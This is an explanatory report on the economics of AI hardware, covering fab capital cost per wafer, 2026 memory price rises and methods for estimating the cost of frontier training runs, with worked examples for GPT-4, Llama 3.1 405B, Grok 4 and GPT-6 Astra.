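The $491 depends on how many wafers the fab makes before its owner has to replace it. The table holds the fab's $28 billion cost and the 38 dies per wafer constant, and changes only how much of the fab's capacity is used and how long the fab lasts.

| Case | Wafers made | Fab capital per wafer | Per accelerator | Share of a $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
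| Full for 5 years | 3 million | $9,333 | $491 | 1.4% |
| Half empty for 5 years | 1.5 million | $18,667 | $982 | 2.8% |
| Full for 7 years | 4.2 million | $6,667 | $351 | 1.0% |
| Full for 10 years | 6 million | $4,667 | $246 | 0.7% |

Running the fab half empty doubles the capital cost per wafer, just as doubling the fab's price would. Capital would then take up 62% of the price of a $30,000 wafer, and running costs could easily use up the rest. The foundry would find it hard to pass the extra cost on to customers, because weak demand is usually why a fab is half empty. Most of the cost would come out of the foundry's profit, and chip buyers might hardly notice.

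A longer tool life helps the foundry in the same way. Once five years of full production have paid for the tools, each additional wafer has no capital cost except repairs and upgrades. The foundry can keep the extra money or lower its prices.

### What a costlier fab does to training

If a new fab cost twice as much to build and equip, each accelerator would have to recover another $491, or 1.4% of its price. Cottier and colleagues found that accelerator chips made up 44% of the amortized hardware and energy cost of training, on average, so a training run would cost about 0.6% more.

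That assumes the companies pass on only the extra dollars. If Nvidia kept selling chips at about 5.5 times their production cost, each chip's price would rise by about $2,700 and the cost of training by 3.4%. If TSMC also kept its percentage margin, and capital were half of its production cost, training would cost about 5% more. If the buildings doubled in price but the tools didn't, the increases would be roughly a quarter as large.

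The fabs' share is also low for a whole data center. According to Longport, an investor site, a one-gigawatt data center of Rubin chips costs about $50 billion and requires 55,000 3nm wafers. At $6,667 of fab capital per wafer, those wafers account for $367 million, or 0.7% of the total. By the site's estimate, the data center also requires 170,000 memory wafers and 6,000 wafers of 5nm logic. Even if each of those needed as much fab capital as a 3nm wafer, the fabs' total share would be only 3%.

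### How shortages raise prices

Scarcity can raise prices far more than construction costs can. When a part is in short supply, the number of accelerators is fixed for a while, and buyers bid against each other. A seller can then charge much more than the chip cost to make, as Nvidia's margin suggests.

The part in shortest supply changed during 2025 from packaging to high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter. TSMC expanded that capacity quickly, and the four companies' share fell to 84% by the end of the year. Over the same period, their share of high-bandwidth memory rose to 97%.

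AI chips used only 10 to 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Phone and computer makers bought most of the rest, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding them, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out. Doubling the price of a $17,000 wafer would add $900 to the cost of a B200, which Nvidia could pay out of its $28,600 gross profit on the chip. Getting more wafers this way will become harder as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to 3nm and AI takes a larger share of the newest capacity.

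Memory rose from 52% of the four companies' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic dies stayed at 13 to 14%. Much of the shift came from putting more memory in each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

### Memory prices in 2026

The price of memory rose sharply in 2026. The shortage began in DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers. Manufacturers have moved much of their capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked form of DRAM, and to server memory, leaving less for everything else.

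Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). The research firm Counterpoint estimates that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown by only about 4% (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). The revenue and shipment figures imply that the average price was about 4.5 times what it had been a year earlier.

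The increases have since slowed. TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, or by 15 to 20% with HBM included, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Nearly half of purchases now fall under long-term agreements that cap the price. TrendForce forecasts a smaller increase each quarter in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these increases would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than in late 2026.

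HBM prices have followed a different schedule because manufacturers sell most HBM under annual contracts. In October 2026 the current generation, HBM3E, still cost about $1.50 per gigabit, or $12 per gigabyte. 董 reports in *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍，押注AI算力军备竞赛重塑定价权* that Samsung was asking about three times as much for 2027 deliveries of the next generation, HBM4. Its rival SK Hynix had reportedly settled on $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia and $40 for AMD, prices the investment bank Cantor heard from people in the industry, according to *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026). Zafar writes in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that another bank, Bernstein, forecasts $53 and expects Nvidia to pass the cost on to its customers.

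A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, so each of these prices implies a memory bill per chip:

| Price | Per gigabyte | For 288 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, October 2026 market price | $12 | $3,456 |
| HBM4 for 2027, TrendForce forecast | $24–44 | $6,912–12,672 |
| HBM4 for Nvidia, reported by Cantor | $32 | $9,216 |
| HBM4 for 2027, Bernstein forecast | $53 | $15,264 |

An increase in the price of HBM from $12 to $32 per gigabyte adds $5,760 to each accelerator, almost twelve times the $491 that doubling the fab's price would add. Scarcity accounts for only part of the increase, because HBM4 is also faster than HBM3E and costs more to make (Han, 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027*).

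Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs will cost large cloud companies about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware. PC Gamer notes that these estimates are of what buyers pay, so they include Nvidia's markup. Going by the figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, the GPUs account for about $1.5 million of the increase and memory for about $1.6 million. Memory for the new rack costs about $2 million, more than five times as much as before and a quarter of the rack's price.

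TrendForce's estimate of memory's share is much higher. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, puts DRAM and flash storage at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These companies also buy memory for ordinary servers and storage, which explains some of the gap. But TrendForce expects their total capital expenditure to grow by 50% in 2027. If memory took 68% of the larger total, spending on everything else would have to fall by about 9%. That seems unlikely while the companies are still expanding their data centers, so the 2027 forecast is probably too high.

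## How the compute cost of a training run is calculated

Researchers estimate the cost of a training run by counting the computation, converting it to chip-hours, and multiplying by a price per chip-hour. Amortized cost and rental cost differ only in the hourly price. Acquisition cost depends on the number of chips, not on how long they run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train on an amortized basis and that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. Both figures come from simple formulas, and a reader can get close to them with a few public numbers.

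### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training changes. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every token, and its training computation is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the computation in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for developers who must check whether a model crosses a legal threshold. It accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%.

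Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the software multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. This takes two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, so the total is about six. Some sources count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves their totals for the same work.

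Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that figure by six times the parameter count gives about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage. In Press's more detailed formulas, these comparisons increase the total by a fraction *n*/(6*d*), where *n* is the length of the passage in tokens and *d* is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. For Llama, *d* is 16,384 and most stages of training used passages of 8,192 tokens, so the increase is about 8%. NVIDIA's count for the model is 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per passage, 9% more than the simple formula gives. For a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, *Apertus* (2025) puts training at 6.74 × 10^24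 FLOP, 7% more than the formula gives.

An error of that size hardly matters next to the other uncertainties, but the error grows with passage length. Llama's last listed stage used passages of 131,072 tokens. At that length, the comparisons take a third more compute than everything the simple formula counts, according to Press's formulas.

A bigger mistake is to count every parameter in a mixture-of-experts model. Many recent models are of this type, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, so *P* must be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 38 billion are active, by Press's calculation. Using the total would make the compute estimate almost 18 times as large as it should be.

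GPT-4 is also a model of this kind, with more than a trillion parameters in total, according to SemiAnalysis. OpenAI has not published the number of active parameters or training tokens, so outsiders can't use the formula and have to base their estimates on the hardware.

### From FLOP to chip-hours

Every accelerator has a peak speed, the most operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait. Real training runs fall well short of it, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and software adds delays of its own. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) defines model FLOPs utilization as the achieved speed divided by the theoretical peak. With it, the conversion is

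*T* = *C* / (3,600 × *H* × *U*)

where *T* is the number of chip-hours, *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, *U* is the utilization and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

The peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers that Meta used, and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Using the speed for the wrong format therefore throws the result off by a factor of two.

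Utilization is harder to know. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. Meta measured 43% when it trained Llama on 8,192 chips. This fell to 41% on 16,384 chips, partly because each group of chips had less work per step. Utilization was 38% in the stage that trained on very long passages.

Meta reached 400 trillion operations per second per chip with 16,384 chips. At that speed, Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 26.4 million chip-hours, but Meta reports 30.84 million, 17% more. The comparisons missing from the simple formula could explain about half of the difference. Restarts after failures probably explain some of the rest, since speed is usually measured while training is running normally.

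Utilization averaged 35% over all the hours that Meta reports. An outsider who assumed 50%, as the Commission does in its examples, would have calculated 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP from the same chip-hours, which is 44% too high.

Published chip-hour figures can also be incomplete. The Swiss model's main run took about 6 million chip-hours, but this excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. Its developers say that a realistic run, including overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which comes to about 8.8 million chip-hours.

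OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100s, and *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days. A 95-day run would take 57 million chip-hours. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so the cluster could have performed at most 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 33% of that maximum, a figure known as utilization.

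When the number of chips and the days of training are known, the cost can be estimated without the FLOP figure. An error in the utilization figure for GPT-4 would therefore change the estimated computation but not the estimated cost.

### The price of a chip in a working cluster

Cottier and colleagues start with the price of the chip and add the server and the network in proportion:

*A* = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

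Here *A* is the acquisition cost per chip. The server factor, 1.64, covers general-purpose processors, memory, the links between chips in the same server, and the seller's markup. The researchers found it by dividing the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server by the price of eight separate chips. They could do this for three generations of hardware, and the results ranged from 1.54 to 1.69.

The networking factor, 1.23, covers the equipment that connects servers to each other. It is based on an Nvidia reference design in which networking makes up about 19% of the cluster's cost. Servers make up the other 81%, so the cluster costs 1/0.81, or about 1.23, times as much as the servers alone. Another expert told the researchers that networking made up 10 to 20% of the cost of A100 clusters.

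The first factor is unnecessary if the price of the whole server is known, as it is for the A100. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $24,900 per chip. Adding the cost of the network brings the total to $30,600 per chip.

The acquisition cost of a training run is *A* multiplied by the number of chips. For GPT-4's 25,000 chips, it is $765 million, close to the published estimate of $800 million. This measure does not depend on the length of the run, so it has one fewer uncertain input than the others.

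*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a later version of the method, which keeps the same two factors but then subtracts 15% because companies that buy thousands of chips usually negotiate a discount. This reduction would lower the GPT-4 figure to $650 million.

### Charging the run for lost value

The amortized method charges the run only for the value the hardware lost during training. Cottier and colleagues took the rate of loss from the price-performance of new chips (computing speed per dollar), which had been improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 10^0.14 = 1.38. If a new chip offers 1.38 times as much speed per dollar as last year's, last year's chip should sell for 1/1.38, or 72%, of its old price.

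The first step is to find out what the chips were worth when the run began:

*V* = *A* × 10^(−*r* × *t*)

*V* is the value of one chip, with its share of the server and network, at the start of training. The rate of loss, *r*, is 0.14, and *t* is the number of years between the chip becoming available and the start of the run.

Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and the method adds 90 days for delivery. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a 95-day run would have started in May 2022, about 1.75 years after the chips became available. By then the chips had lost 43% of their value, and *V* was about $17,400.

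The second step is to work out how much more value they lost during the run:

Amortized hardware cost = *V* × (*T* / 8,760) × *r* × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so dividing *T* by 8,760 converts chip-hours to chip-years. GPT-4's 57 million chip-hours are about 6,500 chip-years. Multiplying *r* by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303, converts it to an ordinary annual rate of 32%. Multiplying the chip-years by $17,400 and 32% gives $36.5 million.

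The formula uses a rate of 32%, although a chip loses only 28% of its value over a full year. It calculates each hour's loss as if the chip still had its value from the start of the run. This slightly overstates the loss, by around 4% for a run of about three months. Cottier and colleagues accept this error because they often know the number of chip-hours but not the length of the run.

### Adding the electricity

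The cost of energy is

Energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average load × PUE × *T*

The rated power is the most a chip and its share of the server should draw, in kilowatts. The average load is the fraction of that power they actually draw during training, which the researchers put at 75% for Nvidia hardware. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data center's total power divided by the power reaching the computers. The researchers used 1.1 for large cloud companies, meaning cooling and power distribution add 10% to the computers' power use.

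An A100 is rated at 400 watts. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, based on an H100 server that draws 10.2 kilowatts with eight 700-watt chips inside. GPT-4's hardware would then have drawn about 0.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and used 34 million kilowatt-hours over the whole run. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost $2.7 million.

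Hardware and energy together come to $39 million, close to the published figure of $40 million. The match shows the method is reproducible, but it doesn't confirm the inputs, because OpenAI has not disclosed what it used.

### Where the money goes

Across the models in Cottier and colleagues' study, the average amortized cost divides as follows:

| Component | Share of amortized cost |
|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% |
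| Rest of the server, including markup | 29% |
| Network between servers | 17% |
| Energy | 9% |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. The first three mostly follow from the method's assumptions rather than from measurements. If energy is 9%, hardware is 91%. The networking factor sets the network's share at 19% of hardware, or 17% of the total. The server factor then splits the rest into 45% for the chips and 29% for the other parts of the server.

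A different server factor would change these shares. Cottier and colleagues cite a cost breakdown of an H100 server that implies a factor of about 1.4. At that value, chips would make up 53% of the amortized cost and the rest of the server only 21%.

Energy's share is the only one that the method calculates separately for each model. It is about 7% in the GPT-4 calculation above, so doubling the electricity price would add less than $3 million. The breakdown omits the buildings around the cluster, their staff and maintenance, and the interest on any loans. It also omits researchers' salaries and the cost of experiments, which the same study estimates separately.

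### Renting instead of owning

The rental method has the shortest formula:

Rental cost = price per chip-hour × *T*

The main difficulty is choosing which rental price to use. Cottier and colleagues collected 90 prices for different chips, cloud companies and dates. For each model, they looked for the price of the relevant chip at the developer's most likely supplier, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, at about the time the developer would have secured the hardware. When they found no exact match, they used the price from the nearest date or for a similar chip.

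The researchers normally used the hourly price for customers who commit to three years, even though a training run lasts only months. Cloud companies charge less per hour for a long commitment. The researchers found from a few quotes they requested that actual prices could be far below the published ones, so they judged the three-year price to be closest to what a large developer would pay.

The rental estimates were still about twice as high as the amortized ones on average. For GPT-4, $39 million spread over 57 million chip-hours is $0.69 per chip-hour, which covers only lost hardware value and electricity. A cloud company's price also has to cover buildings, staff and idle hours, and leave a profit. At twice that rate, about $1.40 per chip-hour, GPT-4 would have cost $80 million to train.

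Some of the gap is therefore real cost that the amortized method omits, and some is the cloud company's profit. A developer with its own data center doesn't pay that profit but still pays for the building, so its true cost for the run is probably between the two figures.

Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized method for frontier models whenever there is enough information. They consider the rental method less reliable for any single model but reliable for measuring how fast costs grow, because a price that is always double the true one doesn't affect the growth rate. The rental method is still useful for a single model when little is known about the hardware purchase. Epoch AI used it for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour.

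### Llama 3.1 405B from FLOP to dollars

Llama is a better test than GPT-4 because Meta published the amount of computation, the type and number of chips, and the chip-hours. The remaining inputs are the hardware price and the start date. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000.

Meta used up to 16,384 chips, so 30.84 million chip-hours would take at least 78 days. Cottier and colleagues assume that a developer needs 60 days after training to evaluate a model and write the paper. Since the model was released in July 2024, training would have begun in early March, about 1.2 years after the first H100s became available.

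| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Published | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours expected | 3.8 × 10^25 / (3,600 × 400 trillion) | 26.4 million |
| Chip-hours used | Published | 30.84 million |
| Acquisition cost per chip | $30,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 | $60,500 |
| Value at start of training | $60,500 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.21) | $41,000 |
| Hardware value lost | $41,000 × (30.84 million / 8,760) × 0.322 | $46.5 million |
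| Energy | 30.84 million hours × 1.05 kW × $0.08 | $2.6 million |
| **Amortized cost** | | **$49 million** |

Epoch AI estimates the cost at about $50 million, in 2023 dollars. The 26.4 million chip-hours expected from the FLOP figure and the achieved speed alone would give an estimate of $42 million.

Press offers a rough check that doesn't use Cottier and colleagues' factors. He assumes that a chip costs $10,000 a year and achieves 300 trillion operations per second, which makes 10^18 FLOP cost about $1. At that rate, Llama's training would cost $38 million. He thinks operating costs could add 50 to 100%, which would bring the total to between $57 million and $76 million. The $50 million estimate falls between his figures with and without operating costs.

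But the result depends heavily on the server factor. Epoch AI also collected public prices for complete H100 servers, which were about $35,000 per chip. Adding the cost of the network brings the acquisition cost to $43,000 per chip instead of $60,500, which lowers the amortized cost of the run to $36 million. A 15% bulk discount would lower it further, to $31 million.

The lower figures are more believable for Meta. The 1.64 factor comes from the three generations before the H100, and H100 servers seem to have carried a smaller markup over the price of their chips. Meta also buys in very large quantities and uses its own server platform. So $50 million is probably too high an estimate of the value its hardware lost, although adding the missing building costs would make up some of the difference.

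The other two measures are the cost of renting the chips and the cost of acquiring them. At $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI describes as the general industry price, renting would have cost $62 million. Across the range of $1.50 to $3, it would have cost $46 million to $93 million. Acquiring 16,384 chips at $60,500 each would have cost $990 million, or about $705 million at the server price.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Suitable for |
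|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | $39 million | $49 million | Comparing the run with the income it brings the hardware's owner |
| Rental cost | About $80 million | $62 million | Budgeting for a developer without hardware |
| Acquisition cost | $765 million | $990 million | Judging how much capital a cluster ties up |

These estimates cover the final training run and are based on the inputs above. The estimate of GPT-4's rental cost uses the average ratio of two to one. Llama's ratio is about 1.3, so the average is a poor estimate for an individual model.

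Acquisition cost also depends on which GPUs are counted as part of the cluster. Meta's network connected about 24,000 H100s, but the company used no more than 16,384 of them for this run. Counting the rest would raise the acquisition cost from $990 million to nearly $1.5 billion.

### How far off the estimates could be

Cottier and colleagues assigned a range to each input and ran a simulation to see how the errors combine. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% range is half to twice the estimate for acquisition cost and 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for amortized cost. By those ranges, GPT-4's acquisition cost could be from $400 million to $1.6 billion, and its amortized cost from $12 million to $160 million.

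The number of chip-hours is the largest source of uncertainty in the cost estimate, since it can be wrong by a factor of three. The price of a GPU can be wrong by a factor of two. Dates matter much less, and changing the assumptions about when chips arrive and training starts moved the estimates by an average of 4 to 10%.

Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 data speculative because they rest on secondhand reports of the hardware and duration. The label means a value could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. That range seems too wide for GPT-4's computation. If the reported hardware and duration are roughly right, the cluster could not have performed more than about three times the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even at full speed.

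The best test would be to compare the estimates with actual bills, but developers seldom publish both their costs and their hardware use. Cottier and colleagues found two models for which they could make the comparison:

- Meta's OPT-175B (2022) ran for 793.5 hours at a logged cost of $2,500 per hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, which is 25% too low, and the amortized method gave $700,000, which is 65% too low.
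- BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had a budget of about $3 million that also covered experiments. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of $1.2 million. The rental estimate was $2 million and the amortized one $0.8 million.

The amortized method gave a figure below the reported cost for both models, as expected if the developers' figures included buildings, staff or a cloud company's profit. Two models are a small sample, though, and both cost a small fraction of what GPT-4 did. The BLOOM comparison also assumes that spending was proportional to energy use.

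### Pricing chips that Google did not sell

Google trained its early Gemini models on TPUs, which it designed for its own data centers and rented to customers but did not sell. Because TPUs had no market price, Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate and a high one.

The low estimate is a manufacturing cost, based on the cost of making an H100 and adjusted for the TPU's lower speed and earlier date. The high estimate is what a GPU of similar speed would have sold for, which includes Nvidia's profit. For the TPU v4, the estimates are $2,203 and $12,119. The researchers used their geometric mean (the square root of the product), about $5,200, and then applied the usual server and networking factors.

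This helps to explain why Gemini 1.0 Ultra appears cheaper to train than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4, yet puts its amortized cost at $30 million. If about 10% of that was energy, the low chip price would reduce the total to around $15 million, and the high one would raise it to $66 million. Which model was cheaper to train therefore depends on which chip price is right.

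Epoch AI has since built a more detailed model of what Google pays Broadcom, which handles production of the chips. The model's median estimate for a TPU v4 is $3,400, a third less than the earlier estimate. At that price, Gemini Ultra's cost would be about $21 million. The median for the newer TPU v7 is $12,000.

These prices don't include Google's spending on chip design. Nvidia's customers pay for its design work through the price of each GPU, so a model trained on TPUs looks cheaper than it was when compared with one trained on GPUs. Adding an equal share of the design cost to the price of each TPU would correct for this, but Google doesn't publish that cost.

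Google has recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, as SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI report. The sale prices will help estimate costs for developers who buy TPUs. Google's own cost will still be lower, because it doesn't pay itself a profit.

### If chips keep their value longer

The rate at which chips lose value has two opposite effects on amortized cost. Chips that lose value slowly are worth more when training starts, but they lose a smaller share of that value during the run. The table shows the GPT-4 calculation at different rates, with everything else unchanged.

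| Rate of loss (orders of magnitude a year) | Value kept after one year | GPT-4's amortized hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 93% | $12 million |
| 0.10 | 79% | $31 million |
| 0.14 (used in the study) | 72% | $37 million |
| 0.18 | 66% | $40 million |
| 0.30 | 50% | $41 million |

Assuming that chips lose value faster hardly raises the calculated cost. In this formula, GPT-4's hardware cost peaks at about $42 million, at a rate of 0.25, and falls at higher rates because the chips would have been worth so little by the time training started. Assuming a slower loss can reduce the cost by two thirds. Cottier and colleagues found smaller changes because the lowest rate they tested was 0.10, which lowered their estimates by 15% on average.

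Recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of the AI chips sold improved by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. That is equivalent to a rate of 0.17, so older chips should have lost value a little faster than the study assumed. But by Epoch AI's figures, the price of a new H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which matches the lowest rate in the table. Used H100s may have lost value faster, because used chips sell for less than new ones. Still, when AI companies want more chips than they can get, an old chip can hold its price even after a better one is released.

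Hardware that loses value slowly at first isn't cheaper over its whole life, because every chip eventually becomes worthless and must lose later whatever value it keeps during one run. An accountant might avoid the problem by spreading the purchase price evenly over the years of use. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years. Spreading the A100's $30,600 over that period gives GPT-4 a hardware cost of $33 million to $66 million, a range that contains the original estimate but not the $12 million one.

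## What frontier training runs cost now

The most expensive training run in Epoch AI's cost data is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates the run's amortized cost at about $500 million in 2023 dollars. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably took almost twice as much computation to train, but the data don't include its cost. At Grok 4's cost per operation, Astra's final run would have cost about $900 million. Both estimates come from outside the companies and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

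### Evidence for the Grok 4 estimate

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, by scaling up from what was known about the training of Grok 3, the previous model. That is equivalent to running 100,000 H100 chips for about 100 days. Epoch AI based the size of the increase largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. For example, slides at the launch suggested that Grok 4 had about as much pre-training as Grok 3 and much more reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

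Two calculations convert the chip-hours into dollars. The rental calculation uses a price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and gives $490 million. The amortized calculation, which includes 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, gives the same result. This agreement doesn't confirm the chip-hour count, because both calculations use the same figure of 246 million. If the true number were twice as high, both results would double.

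The amortized figure also depends on how quickly the chips lose value. With the formulas and prices used above for Llama 3.1, the same chip-hours would cost $310 million to $350 million for a run starting in January 2025, depending on the price of electricity. By then the H100 had been available for two years and would have lost almost half its value under those formulas.

The chip-hours and the FLOP figure also don't quite match. To perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, each H100 would have to average 565 trillion operations per second, or 57% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Meta reached 38 to 43% with Llama. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, which would double the peak speed. If it didn't, one of the two estimates is off. At Meta's speed of 400 trillion operations per second, 246 million chip-hours would produce only 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Performing 5 ×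 10^26 FLOP would take about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million to rent at $2 an hour.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its data on models from Epoch AI, so it is not an independent check on the computation. It does make its own estimate that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 154,000. Different assumptions about the power supply could explain the gap, so the lower estimate doesn't mean that training cost half as much.

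The cost estimate may be too low, but the size of xAI's data center limits by how much. Colossus 1, in Memphis, has over 200,000 accelerators, according to Matsuoka. Running 200,000 of them continuously for five months would use 730 million chip-hours, three times the estimate, and cost about $1.5 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

Rental prices can change a lot. Matsuoka reports that xAI has since leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $8.60 per accelerator-hour. At that price, Grok 4's chip-hours would cost $2.1 billion. The lease may include newer chips or other services, so it isn't a reliable measure of the market price for an H100. But a developer renting the same cluster in 2026 would probably pay far more than $490 million for the same run.

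### GPT-6 Astra

In December 2026 Our World in Data reported that OpenAI's Astra had the highest estimate of training computation in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's $500 million for 5 × 10^26 FLOP works out to $1 per 10^18 FLOP. At that rate, Astra's run would have cost $940 million in 2023 dollars. This rough estimate assumes that OpenAI paid as much per operation as xAI.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described the training hardware rather than the cost. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Astra its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman also gave the number of GPUs but declined to discuss the model's internal details.

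Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the hardware was Grace Blackwell, a newer generation than Grok 4's H100s, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The article describes about 100,000 server racks, but at 72 GPUs per rack that would be 7.2 million GPUs, so OpenAI's own count is far more plausible.

Newer chips could make the true cost lower than $940 million. Nvidia rates each GPU in these racks at about 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, 2.5 times the H100's rate. At about $4 million per rack, each GPU costs $56,000, 1.6 times the price of an H100 with its share of a server. An operation therefore costs about 37% less on the new hardware than on an H100, which would bring Astra's run down to about $590 million.

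Starting from the hardware gives a similar result. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of these GPUs would perform 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 109 days, a realistic length for a large run, and use 261 million GPU-hours. Matsuoka's cost formula spreads the purchase price over four years, then adds electricity and 25 cents an hour for operations. With the rack price above, it gives about $2 per GPU-hour, or a little over $500 million for the run.

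These two lower figures are costs to the owner of the hardware. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing capacity (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), so it also pays the owner's profit. Cottier and colleagues found that renting costs about twice as much as owning on average, which would put OpenAI's bill at $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion. So $0.9 billion is a reasonable guess at what OpenAI paid, but probably too high for the owner's cost. That $0.9 billion is only about 2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

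The FLOP figure is uncertain too. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces Epoch AI's rules for grading its estimates. An estimate is "confident", meaning probably right within a factor of three, if a technical paper states how many chips the developer used and for how long. It is "likely", meaning within a factor of ten, if the source is trustworthy but vague. OpenAI's statements about Astra fit "likely" better, since they give an approximate number of chips but no duration.

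A factor of ten either way would put the cost between $94 million and $9.4 billion. That range is too wide here, because 100,000 of these GPUs at 40% utilization would finish the smallest run in 11 days and take three years to finish the largest.

### OpenAI's earlier models

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably the most expensive OpenAI model before Astra whose training cost can be estimated. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives 185 million chip-hours and a rental cost of about $390 million. The cost is $130 million if all three inputs are at the low end and $1.2 billion if all are at the high end.

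A newer model doesn't always cost more. GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less computation. OpenAI was getting large gains from post-training. Scaling up post-training to use as much computation as GPT-4.5 would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks competition made OpenAI unwilling to wait. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more computation than GPT-4.5, and Astra apparently did.

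### Claims of several billion dollars

Some people outside the laboratories give much higher figures. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, says training a frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion and that a developer needs $20 billion to $30 billion in revenue to recover that, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. The article doesn't name a model or explain the calculation. Cisco sells networking equipment for data centers, so Patel may know a lot about what clusters cost, but he is not reporting his own company's training bills.

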